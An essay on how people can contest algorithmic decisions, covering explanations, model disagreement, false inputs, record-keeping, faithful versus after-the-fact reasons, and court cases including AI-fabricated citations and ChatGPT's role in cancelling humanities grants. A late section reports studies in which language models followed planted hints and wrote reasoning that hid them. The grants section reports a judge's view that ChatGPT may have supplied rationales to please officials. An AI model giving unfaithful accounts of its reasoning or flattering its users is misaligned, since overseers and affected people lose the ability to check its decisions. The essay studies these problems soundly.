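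A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome, and the same explanation can serve both recourse and contest. One example is "if the file had recorded care on four nights a week, your claim would have succeeded". This is absurd as recourse, since the child would have to start sleeping worse, but it helps the parent contest the decision by showing which record to challenge. The explanation is only a start, because a contest also needs a route for making the challenge and a process for reviewing it. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, consider contest broader than recourse for this reason.

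Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask which kinds of information should get a decision overturned. They examine counterfactuals and two other popular tools, LIME and Anchors. LIME shows whether each input pushes the score up or down in cases close to this one. Anchors looks for a few conditions that practically settle the outcome in similar cases. For the parent, it might find that "no care at night and at school until three" leads to a refusal almost regardless of the other entries.

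### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be correct. It is correct by the true facts, or "normatively correct", if, for instance, a bank lends to someone who will repay, or a school fails a student who really cheated. Nobody can observe such facts directly, so the decider estimates them from features (measured properties such as salary or debt) and accepts some risk of error. A decision is correct on the evidence, or "epistemically correct", if the person's features justify it at the level of risk the decider has chosen. A bank's loan to a well-paid customer with few debts is correct on the evidence, even if the customer then has an accident and can't repay.

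Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that a family with features *x* qualifies, and let *τ* be the threshold. The correct decision on the evidence, meaning the true values of the features, is to grant the claim if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. The agency doesn't know *p* and may not know *x*, so it grants the claim if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate of *p* and *x̃* is the features recorded in the file. The decision can go wrong because the model estimates badly or because the file is false. The refusal of the parent's claim can therefore be wrong on the evidence even though it matches the file.

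These definitions lead to four levels of complaint. The strongest is that the decision was wrong given the true facts, and the next is that it was wrong given the evidence. The third, "somewhere contestability", is that the model would decide wrongly for somebody with similar features. The weakest, "somewhere inaccuracy", is that some of the model's probability estimates for similar people are inaccurate, whether or not any decision is wrong. Nearly every model makes mistakes about someone, so only the two strongest complaints give the agency a reason to reverse this refusal.

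### Errors somewhere nearby

People often notice a fault when an explanation clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example using a public set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. The model was deliberately crude, with 68 per cent of its decisions correct, compared with 70 per cent if everyone had been approved. It seems wrong that asking for more money should help, but if both requests deserve the same answer, the model's mistake may be approving the larger one rather than refusing the smaller one.

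They prove the point with a small mathematical example, recast here for the care allowance. Suppose an assessor rates each child's need from 0 to 1, and the true probability that the family qualifies equals the rating. With a threshold of 0.50, the agency should grant claims rated above 0.50 and refuse the rest. A faulty model doubles ratings below 0.50 and converts higher ratings to 2 minus twice the rating. At the same threshold, it grants claims rated between 0.25 and 0.75.

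A family with a rating of 0.20 gets a score of 0.40 and is refused. A counterfactual shows that a rating of 0.26 would have given a score of 0.52 and succeeded. The family can fairly say that such a tiny difference shouldn't matter. But the agency should have refused both claims, so the mistake is in favour of the family with the higher rating.

LIME shows even less. A family rated 0.60 gets a score of 0.80, and LIME shows that a higher rating would lower the score. That is clearly a fault, because greater need should never count against a family. But the model correctly grants this claim and all those rated within 0.10 of it, so LIME has found a fault in the scores but no wrong decision.

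Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusion is too pessimistic for Anchors. They consider an anchor that conflicts with a rule people accept as sufficient for the opposite result, and again find only that there is an error somewhere nearby. But their counterexample is a person the rule doesn't cover. If a correct rule does cover the person, the decision is wrong. Lenders seldom have such rules, because heavy debts can outweigh even a very high salary, but statutes often contain them. If the law granted the allowance for every child on a ventilator, the parent of such a child could win with the refusal letter and a copy of the statute.

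The results also concern people who compare an explanation with general intuitions about how decisions should work, whereas the parent knows a particular fact, which is much more useful. The parent would immediately spot the false entry from a counterfactual about four nights of care, but not from one about school hours, and can't choose which one the software produces.

### When equally good models disagree

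Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally good models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. An agency could retrain with different choices and get many models that perform equally well in tests but score some families very differently.

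Suppose the agency trains 100 such models, and 35 of them would grant the parent's claim. Either those 35 are wrong or the other 65 are, depending on which decision is correct on the evidence. A model drawn at random from this process therefore has an estimated chance of at least 0.35 of deciding the claim wrongly. In general, the lower bound on the chance of error is the smaller of the two shares. The 100 models are only a sample of those the process could have produced, so the estimate could easily be off by 0.05.

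This result is elegant because it doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. It would also embarrass an agency that had presented its score as objective. But the 0.35 describes the process before anyone knows which model the agency will use, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. The agency has already picked its model, and if refusal is correct on the evidence, that model got it right.

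The bound is also the same whichever way the majority went. If 65 models would grant the claim and the agency happened to use one of the 35 that would refuse it, the parent would have a much better complaint, but the bound would still be 0.35. Since the smaller of two shares can't exceed one half, the bound can never establish that an error is more likely than not.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are correct, but the parent's problem is a false entry in the file. All 100 models would read the same file and might unanimously refuse the claim because of that entry, in which case the bound would be zero. The theorem also assumes that the agency has no good reason to prefer its chosen model, and the bound depends on how the agency builds the others. An agency that varied only the random starting numbers might find far less disagreement than one that also tried different types of model. Freiesleben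 and colleagues want the comparison models sampled at random from all the plausible ones, without regard to the person's features. Someone outside the agency would have to check that this was done.

Disagreement among models is a good reason for a person to look at the claim again, but a weak reason to reverse the decision without doing so.

### The missing nights

Wrong inputs are much stronger evidence that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model decides correctly given true inputs, and the person can prove that the true inputs would change its answer, then the decision was wrong on the evidence. The agency can then reject that conclusion only by questioning its own model.

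In the care-allowance case, the parent first has to learn that the file records "no care at night". The parent then has to prove otherwise, which may be difficult, since families don't usually keep records of the care they give at night. Somebody then has to run the model on the corrected file. The factor list can't replace this step, because its figure of minus 0.20 doesn't predict the new score. If the corrected score is 0.56, as supposed earlier, the claim passes the threshold, and by its own standard the agency should reverse the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people try a limited number of alternative inputs, which they call "what-if" access.

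If the corrected score is instead 0.47, the parent fails this test despite having proved that the agency relied on a false fact. A tribunal might still reasonably rule for the parent, because the question under the statute is who is the most sensible person to give care, and several broken nights a week could change the answer even if they don't move the score far enough. Passing the wrong-input test is therefore enough to show that a refusal should be reversed, but it isn't necessary.

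This argument is also in some tension with the one from multiplicity. Here the parent relies on the model's verdict once the file is correct, but in the multiplicity argument the parent claims that the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of model. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, but a parent who won on multiplicity would have weakened the grounds for relying on the 0.56.

### Evidence the model never saw

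The remaining kind is evidence about something outside the model's inputs. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a sensible professor would take them into account even if the detection software couldn't process them. Similarly, the parent's child might panic when strangers help with washing. That affects whether a visiting carer could do the job, but the model may have no input for it.

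Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends a right to present facts that an agency's software doesn't consider. If the law grants a disability benefit for "medical necessity", the agency shouldn't treat the factors in its software as the only way to prove it.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence are wrong no more often, on average, than decisions based on less. They assume the best possible model in both cases. Their proof also counts every mistake equally, so it works for a threshold of one half, like the agency's, but not for every threshold. For example, a bank might lend only when the chance of repayment is above 90 per cent. If 100 applicants each appear to have a 95 per cent chance, it lends to all of them and is wrong about five. New evidence then shows that 50 of them will certainly repay and the other 50 have a 90 per cent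 chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 45 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from five to 45. Refusing them could still make sense if the bank loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan.

The harder problem is that the agency has no model that includes panic at strangers, so it can't rerun the decision with that fact included, and the parent has to persuade someone that the fact matters. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to end in negotiation. The parent has new evidence and so needs a reviewer who can look at the facts again and make a fresh decision. Lyons and colleagues explain that in Australia a merits review allows this, while a court in judicial review can usually only send the case back.

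### Two judgments nobody could find

A recent Indian case shows how well contesting a decision can work when the stated reasons are easy to check. On 11 August 2026, the Commissioner of Customs (Import-I) in Mumbai issued an order against Quanta Logistics, a Chennai-based company, citing two Supreme Court judgments. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court quashes Customs order* that the company's lawyer argued that neither judgment appeared in any database, that they might be AI hallucinations, and that the Commissioner had used AI without thinking independently about the case. The company had asked for copies of the judgments on 1 September and received none.

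On 30 October, the Bombay High Court set the order aside with the customs department's agreement. Jha (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Judgments* that the judges told the Commissioner to decide the matter again within eight weeks.

The company found its ground for contesting the order without access to the customs department's computers, because anyone can look up a Supreme Court judgment. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) compares this with a hypothetical order based on an unexplained risk score. An importer can't look up the score and can only ask the department how it was calculated, which will help only if the department kept the inputs and someone there has the authority to rerun the calculation.

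The Bombay order establishes less than the headlines suggest. It sets out the company's account, but it doesn't record that the judges checked the citations or that the department admitted using AI, and it doesn't describe how the original order was drafted. It also leaves the customs dispute itself undecided. The same Commissioner's office will rule on it again and could reach the same result with genuine citations.

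Eight weeks earlier, India's Supreme Court had gone further and cancelled a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees. A customs officer in Surat had imposed it on Vijay Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown ones, and the Gujarat High Court had dismissed his appeal. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, Justice Datta (2026) wrote that the judges had checked each of the officer's citations. Some cases did not exist or had fake citations, and some real ones didn't support what the officer had drawn from them. The court sent the case to a different officer of the same rank. In a separate Gujarat case, reported by Thyagarajan in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*, a state tax officer admitted using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments.

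Datta relied on an earlier ruling that a decision citing fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the fakes affected the result. This test is much easier for a challenger to meet than the wrong-input test, which requires proof that correcting the input would have changed the outcome. It suits invented judgments, because no decision-maker has an excuse for citing them. If it applied to every input error, agencies would have to reopen claims over details as minor as a misspelt street name, and would soon have no time for new claims.

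### What the agency has to keep

Most challenges require evidence that only the agency can preserve. To test the parent's correction, the agency needs the file as it stood on the day of the decision, the exact version of the model, and the threshold. To test whether equally good models disagree, it also needs the training data and a description of how it chose among models. If the agency has overwritten the file or retrained the model without saving the old version, the parent may have a good ground for a challenge but no way to prove that it affected the decision.

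*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a test for what an organisation should record when it settles a disputed question. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the outcome, see the limits of what it establishes, work through the decision again and challenge it. If nobody can repeat the decision because it involved judgment, the organisation should note that in the record. The record must also be accurate about how the decision was made, though the decision need not be right. The parent needs an honest record of the refusal because it would contain the false entry and show that the agency had relied on it.

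Software can verify only a small part of this. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 copies, each with a single defect. The standard automatic check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge were all blank. More elaborate checks can catch more defects, but they all accept a record that is false but consistent.

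Brandes also examined the European Union's public database of the reasons online platforms give for removing posts or restricting accounts. Its format has room for full answers to four of the ten questions that Brandes thinks a record must answer, and partial answers to two more. It has no place for why the matter was disputed, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision or how to challenge it. In a sample of one entry from each of 25 platforms, 18 had no free-text explanation of why the content broke the rule. The exact count is uncertain because a language model classified the entries, though Brandes checked its work. The lack of information about how to challenge a decision is less serious than it sounds, since platforms must separately tell the affected user how to seek redress. But a researcher or campaigner who read the database would struggle to find grounds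 on which anyone could challenge a decision.

### Gaming, and who decides what is correct

Information that helps honest people contest a decision can help dishonest people too. If parents learn through what-if access that three nights of care would be enough, some will falsely claim three nights. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that their account works best when both sides want the right answer, and that in many real disputes they don't.

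The risk is smaller than it might seem when a parent contests a decision, because the parent has to prove a fact about the past. A parent who learns that nights matter still needs a doctor's letter. The agency can also ask for the parent's corrections and evidence before it reruns the model, so that nobody can adjust a story to fit the threshold. Recourse carries more risk because it tells people in advance which features to change, and some will change a feature without changing what it is supposed to measure. An agency has a better case for withholding details when evidence is easy to fake and honest people would gain little from seeing them, as with the secret list at the airport.

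Contesting a decision also takes work. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government about contesting AI decisions. One group worried that too many objections would block decision-making, and others said that the burden of contesting shouldn't fall only on the people harmed. Some faults are also very hard for one person to detect. The parent can spot a false entry about nights but can't tell from a single refusal that the model treats single fathers worse than married ones.

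A more fundamental objection is that calling a decision mistaken requires a standard of correctness. Freiesleben and colleagues use the decider's own standard. Their definitions assume a hidden yes-or-no fact, such as whether a borrower will repay, and a threshold the decider has already chosen. Using the decider's standard helps in negotiation, because an agency can't easily disown its own principles. But it leaves out the parent's best legal argument, that the statute contains no threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people may also challenge a decider's principles, or data that reflect past discrimination, but they set those disputes aside.

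It is also doubtful that "most sensible" refers to a hidden fact, since caseworkers can agree on the facts and still disagree about the answer. Dignum and colleagues judge reasons against "agreed-upon" requirements. If a computer is to help settle the dispute, they want a strict list of the arguments and evidence it will accept. They also want people to be able to contest the list, so someone has to settle those disputes too.

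A person can still contest a decision when the standard is incomplete. The parent and the agency can agree that a false record of the child's nights is a fault without agreeing on what "most sensible" means. For other disagreements, they need a person or body with the authority to interpret the statute and explain its choice. Courts and tribunals have long handled vague words this way. Their rulings on "most sensible" would also be open to argument, but the parent would at least have had a chance to tell somebody about the child's nights.

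## Whether the stated reason must be the one that produced the decision

Suppose a language model wrote the better of the two letters to the parent after the score had determined the refusal. A tribunal might agree with every step of the letter's argument about visiting carers and uphold the refusal. Some people would say the parent has received an adequate reason, because the argument supports the result. Others would say the letter misleads the parent about why the claim failed.

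### The case for a sound justification

Some philosophers argue that people who ask for reasons want to know why a decision is correct, and that an account of how it came about rarely tells them. They imagine two models. The first, which may be completely opaque, makes a recommendation. The second, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for whatever the first recommends. The argument need not match anything that happened inside the first model. A human decision-maker reads the argument and accepts or rejects the recommendation.

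In their medical example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. He comes from a community where food matters a great deal, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. The model recommends palliative care, partly because Dave belongs to a particular ethnic group. Ethnicity correlates with things that matter to the decision, such as patients' preferences and susceptibility to side effects. A faithful explanation would mention his ethnicity, which might lead Dave to reject good advice, whereas a justification would mention how much food matters to him, which his doctor had overlooked.

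Models often rely on proxies like this, so a faithful explanation may be a list of proxies. But the proxy can be exactly what people need to know. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. Black patients tended to cost less than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their need. The philosophers are right that learning about the proxy doesn't settle whether need is the right criterion. But a second model defending the algorithm's choices would presumably have written about patients' illnesses, and its readers would have had little reason to ask about cost.

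The philosophers also compare system A, which is right 99 per cent of the time and gives no reasons, with system B, which is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an argument for each answer. They say that whether a user should follow A when the two disagree depends on B's argument, because A is still wrong in one case out of a hundred, and the argument may show that this is such a case.

Suppose both systems answer yes or no on 10,000 claims and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 2,060 claims, of which A gets 1,980 right and B gets 80 right. Suppose also that an official accepts B's argument in 90 per cent of the cases where B alone is right, which is 72 claims. If the official also accepts B's argument in more than 72 of the 1,980 claims that A alone gets right, or about 3.6 per cent, following B's arguments does more harm than good.

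An argument could pass that test if it pointed to something the official could look up, such as a hospital record that rules out A's answer. A fluent paragraph about what is sensible probably couldn't. The philosophers expect mistakes to be easier to spot when a model has to defend them, since a defence of a wrong answer must contain a factual error, an omission or a bad inference. But somebody still has to notice the flaw, and nobody at the agency noticed the factual error in the letter to the parent.

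A legal argument also supports accepting a sound justification even if it didn't produce the decision. Legal reasons belong to institutions, which may have no single motive. Three members of a tribunal can sign the same judgment because one finds the statute clear, another trusts a colleague and the third wants the case finished. The losing party can challenge the argument in the judgment, but can't normally demand to know why each member signed it.

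In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court disapproved of letting lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached a decision on livestock market fees, comparing it to questioning a judge about a judgment. Similarly, under the *Chenery* rule, the agency itself must have given the reason before the case reached court, but no one has to prove that the reason motivated anyone. On this view, courts should treat a machine-written reason like any other and ask whether it is sound and whether the agency applies it consistently.

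Consistency matters because individually sound justifications can hide discrimination. In another of the philosophers' examples, a bank's model rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The second model's justification is that his score is below 720. But the bank's model rejects similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a banker who reads one file at a time may see nothing wrong. The philosophers propose auditing the justifications across many files, which would reveal the two thresholds without anyone looking inside the model.

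This works in Sam's case because the second model always cites the credit score. If it instead cited whatever looked worst in each file, such as Sam's short employment record and the next Black applicant's high rent, the letters would never contradict one another. An auditor would then have to compare the outcomes for similar applicants rather than rely on the letters.

### Finding bias and error

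Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want an explanation to report considerations that actually contributed to the recommendation, not confabulations. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, puts a Black applicant called April among his top three candidates, but the company's software doesn't. If the software gives no explanation, any choice Herbert makes is arbitrary, because he can't tell whether the software is biased or has detected something he missed, such as a tendency for people with April's combination of qualifications to leave soon for better jobs.

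Suppose Herbert learns that the software relied heavily on April's university, hobbies and postcode. He may recognise that the university is a historically Black college and the postcode covers a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the software rated otherwise similar candidates. If another model had written the best case for leaving April out, it probably wouldn't have mentioned her university, hobbies or postcode.

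Faithful reasons also help Herbert find out what he and the software disagree about. If he has overestimated April's experience, he can check her CV. But he and the software may weigh the same facts differently. Suppose Herbert and the software both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software disregards the degree and treats the bribe as evidence against April's integrity, while Herbert thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company. To resolve the disagreement, he needs to know what role the bribe played in the recommendation. An argument composed afterwards might improve his thinking, but he wouldn't learn this from it.

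Baum and colleagues accept an explanation that gives only the most important considerations, and they allow that a simpler model imitating the original in similar cases might supply them. This makes their standard more practical, but the simpler model can be wrong about the decisive factor.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives the example of a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, using data in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. The system relies on ethnicity, but the explanation tool attributes its prediction to age. Because of the correlation, the explanation would still predict many of the system's outputs correctly. A reader who tested it on a few ordinary cases might conclude that it was faithful.

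### Whether a reason binds its giver

Peters focuses mainly on how giving a reason affects later decisions. A manager who tells a rejected applicant that she lacked experience can expect criticism for hiring someone with less experience the following week. To avoid this, the manager will tend to treat experience as important from then on, even if it had little to do with the first decision. An explanation tool has no such effect on the model it describes, so a false explanation stays false until a programmer corrects it.

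Peters answers people who say that human decisions are just as opaque as a machine's by pointing out that the reasons people give can influence their later choices. Those who make the comparison often cite experiments by Petter Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly switched the photographs, and then asked them to explain a choice they hadn't made. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway. But when they were later shown the same pair again, they tended to choose the face they had defended. In a 2018 study of political attitudes, researchers gave people false feedback about their own answers. Their attitudes changed, and the change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for their supposed views.

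These experiments support Peters's claim about later conduct, but they weaken the argument that a reason must have produced a decision to bind anyone. Participants invented their reasons and then followed them, so the reasons helped to predict the next choice even though they did not explain the first. The parent needs to know what produced the first decision, but other families may care more about whether the agency will stick to what it wrote.

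Even if its software can't bind itself to the reason in a decision letter, an agency could do so by adopting that reason as a rule and checking later decisions against it. It could also give a language model the agency's earlier letters along with each new claim, though it would have to test whether they influenced the results. Peters's argument doesn't rule out either approach, because Peters compares a single person with a single machine and sets aside combinations of the two.

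Peters also warns that explanations written in human terms may win trust for the wrong reason. People learn to expect that someone who gives a reason will try to act consistently with it. If a system's explanations read like those of a conscientious official, readers may assume that something makes the system act consistently with its stated reasons too. Telling them otherwise would correct this mistake but might make them reluctant to use a system that is usually right. Peters thinks this trade-off needs more research.

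### Contrived reasons in court

American courts usually accept an agency's stated reasons without examining its motives, but this deference has limits. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department willing to request it before the Justice Department did.

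Chief Justice Roberts thought the evidence could have supported the decision, but concluded that the stated reason was contrived. He sent the matter back to the department because the duty to explain requires "genuine justifications for important decisions". Justice Thomas objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

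In the ruling, Roberts accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and that political priorities don't by themselves make a decision unlawful. But he rejected a significant mismatch between the decision and the only reason given for it.

The mismatch in the care-allowance letter could be at least as large, since the score settled the claim and the argument about carers came later. But Ross's staff had looked for a reason to give, whereas officials at the agency might honestly believe that their letter described the decision. *Department of Commerce* doesn't settle whether a court could treat the letter as contrived because it is inaccurate, or whether pretext requires someone who knows the real reason and conceals it. The Australian test in *Wingfoot* fits the problem better, because it requires the actual path of reasoning whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

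### Testing what a language model leaves out

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding something to the prompt that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of reasoning problems. In one version, they showed the models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). In another, they suggested an answer in the question. Both changes led the models to wrong answers, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible explanations for these answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

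Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. Its researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

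Later in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind made the task harder, so that a model had to work through several steps to act on the planted influence. The models then tended to write those steps down. The researchers distinguished reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that merely rationalises it, and suggested that the first kind is much easier to monitor. This is less reassuring for decisions about benefits, because a surname can influence a model without any written calculation.

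Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often a current model would leave an influence out of its stated reasons. The care-allowance agency could still use the method. It could change only the parent's nationality in a file and, if the decision changed, check whether the stated reasons mentioned nationality. This would detect only the influences that somebody thought to test, and a model could pass the test for nationality but fail it for disability. It would still give the agency evidence that it couldn't get by reading the letters.

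### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Scholars' associations and individual grantees sued, and a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled for them on 7 May 2026. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes both the reasons that grantees received and how officials chose the grants, so the two can be compared.

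NEH staff first rated grants for their connection to subjects that the new administration opposed, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two members of DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". He also went back to grants staff had marked as unconnected to these subjects.

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". The answer had to be under 120 characters and start with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. Since the verdict came first, the explanation could do little except justify it.

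Many of the explanations were weak. One project studied how the plastics industry had persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the industry's influence on officials and added the tag "#DEI". Another project would have digitised old books with movable flaps, which ChatGPT connected to DEI because the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McMahon wrote that it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred what the men wanted and supplied rationales to please them. She had no experiment to confirm this, and the words "at all" in the question may have been enough to produce many of the positive answers.

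Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He objected to cancelling projects whose rationales showed no DEI component, but told Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation and sent the cancellation letters under his name.

One version of the letter told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and materially failed to comply with the terms of their grants. It also cited the President's agenda and an executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Noncompliance was the letter's most specific accusation, but McMahon found that nobody had examined whether individual recipients had broken their terms.

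In the lawsuit, the government first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none of them showed how officials had selected the grants or that they had used AI. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including evidence of the keyword searches and of ChatGPT's role. She later cited *Department of Commerce* to explain why a court need not accept a record that omits the material behind the decision.

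McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The DOGE officials had no legal authority to make them, because Congress had given authority over NEH grants to the NEH's chairperson. The cancellations also violated the First Amendment, because officials had targeted grants for the views they associated with those grants. And they violated the Fifth Amendment's equal protection guarantee. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes her finding that DOGE "blatantly used protected characteristics as criteria for grant termination".

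McMahon didn't decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, although the American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, announced a ruling in their favour "on all counts". Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful whether her court could hear those claims, and the other grounds gave the plaintiffs the same remedy. The case therefore doesn't establish that reasons written by ChatGPT fail hard-look review. According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. This is a trial court's ruling, so it doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court can reverse it.

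The government had also argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon rejected this, as the title of SDNY Blog's *“The Devil Made Me Do It” Defense Rejected* suggests. The argument was weak on the facts because officials had chosen the question, decided what to do with the answers and overruled the acting chairman. It would be somewhat stronger if an agency had asked a neutral question and the model had relied on race without anyone knowing, but people would still have chosen the model and acted on its output.

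The judgment supports requiring the operative reason, because the constitutional grounds depended on how officials had selected the grants. A court that looked only at the letters would have reviewed claims about priorities and compliance instead. Better letters alone wouldn't have solved the problem, since the Constitution forbids cancelling a grant on some grounds even if an official could have given a lawful one. The finding about authority depended instead on who had decided, so the court could have reached it even if every reason had been sincere.

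It is less clear whether officials acted on ChatGPT's rationales. They put about 1,477 grants on their lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". For many grants, the date of the award may have mattered more than anything ChatGPT wrote. A court that treated the spreadsheet as a complete account of the decisions would have repeated the mistake of assuming that a stated reason was the real one.

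### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about which kind of reason helps people catch mistakes, and an experiment could test that. Researchers could take several thousand old benefit claims whose correct outcomes are known from later investigation and run them through a model with planted faults, such as false entries about night-time care or a penalty for single fathers. One group of reviewers would receive an accurate account of what produced each result, a second would receive the best justification another model could write, and a third would receive both. The researchers would then count how many wrong decisions each group caught and how many correct ones it overturned.

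If the group with justifications did as well as the others, including on the planted faults, it would be hard to argue that reviewers need the operative reason to find errors. If that group approved more wrong decisions, that would be evidence against the philosophers' assumption that bad decisions produce visibly bad arguments. The researchers would also need to count correct decisions that were overturned because, as the arithmetic about systems A and B shows, even a small rate of misleading arguments can cause more mistakes than good arguments catch.

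A second experiment could test Peters's claim about later conduct. In 2022, Peters knew of no study comparing how accurately human reasons and machine explanations predict future decisions. Researchers could give people one month's refusal letters, some from caseworkers and some from software, and ask them to predict the next month's decisions.

Neither experiment would settle cases where the law forbids a particular ground for a decision. If the parent suspected that nationality had lowered the score, the agency would have to find out whether it had. A convincing argument about visiting carers wouldn't resolve the complaint, however well such arguments had performed in tests.

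## Whether a human being must have weighed the reason

Suppose the agency fixes the mismatch between its letters and its scores. It has a language model read the statute and the file, make findings and then decide, and tests show that the decisions depend on the findings. The parent now gets a letter that is sound and faithful, although no official has considered the claim. Some lawyers would call the letter inadequate because they think a reason must be held by a person.

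### The case for a reasoner

Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* that in many cases a human being should have to write the rationale and respond in it to the points the applicant raised. He takes accountability literally, as giving an account of how and why something happened.

Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions. When a video shows a driver running a red light, a short description from a computer is enough. Software can also rule on an online application for a sport fishing licence, if the applicant can appeal to a person fairly soon and fairly nearby. He thinks such decisions are relatively rare. The care allowance falls outside the exception because the family depends on the money and somebody has to apply the words "most sensible".

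Defenders of AI drafting might compare the model to a clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale replies that a clerk has some experience of the world to which they apply legal reasoning, whereas a model only predicts the next token and can't understand what a refusal will do to someone. But the fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't settle how well it can apply a statute, since a language model helped to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by the same mechanism.

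The point about understanding is harder to dismiss. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, makes a similar one in *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers. He says that an oral hearing is valuable partly because a fellow human being listens, and that officials need to stay involved to produce fair results in unusual cases. But listening happens at hearings and on the telephone, and a parent who only ever receives a letter can't tell whether its author sympathised.

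### What a minister has to read

Pasquale also relies on existing law, particularly *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. First Nations women considered the area sacred but did not want to disclose their grounds publicly. The minister, Robert Tickner, had a statutory duty to consider the representations people made to him, but he relied on a summary of some important ones. The Federal Court of Australia held that this was not enough. Justice Burchett held that the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to "apply his own mind to the issues". Justice Kiefel wrote that "a mere summary" could not suffice, because the minister would then be considering somebody else's view of the representations.

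Later law is less strict than those passages suggest. Joseph McQueen asked a minister to restore his cancelled visa, and a lower court held that the minister should have read his representations personally. The High Court of Australia unanimously disagreed in *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). According to Benchmark (2024), a digest of court decisions, the judges reasoned that the law treats a department's collective knowledge as the minister's own, so a minister may rely on briefs that accurately summarise the material. The court had already held in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs and another v Peko-Wallsend Limited and others* (1986) that ministers could use summaries unless these left out a material fact.

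Australian law therefore meets only part of Pasquale's demand. It requires the responsible person to form a view on the points that matter, but lets other people do the reading. It is less clear whether software may do the reading. The rule about collective knowledge makes sense if somebody in the department knows the material and can vouch for the summary. If only a model has read the parent's file, the department has no such knowledge for the minister to rely on.

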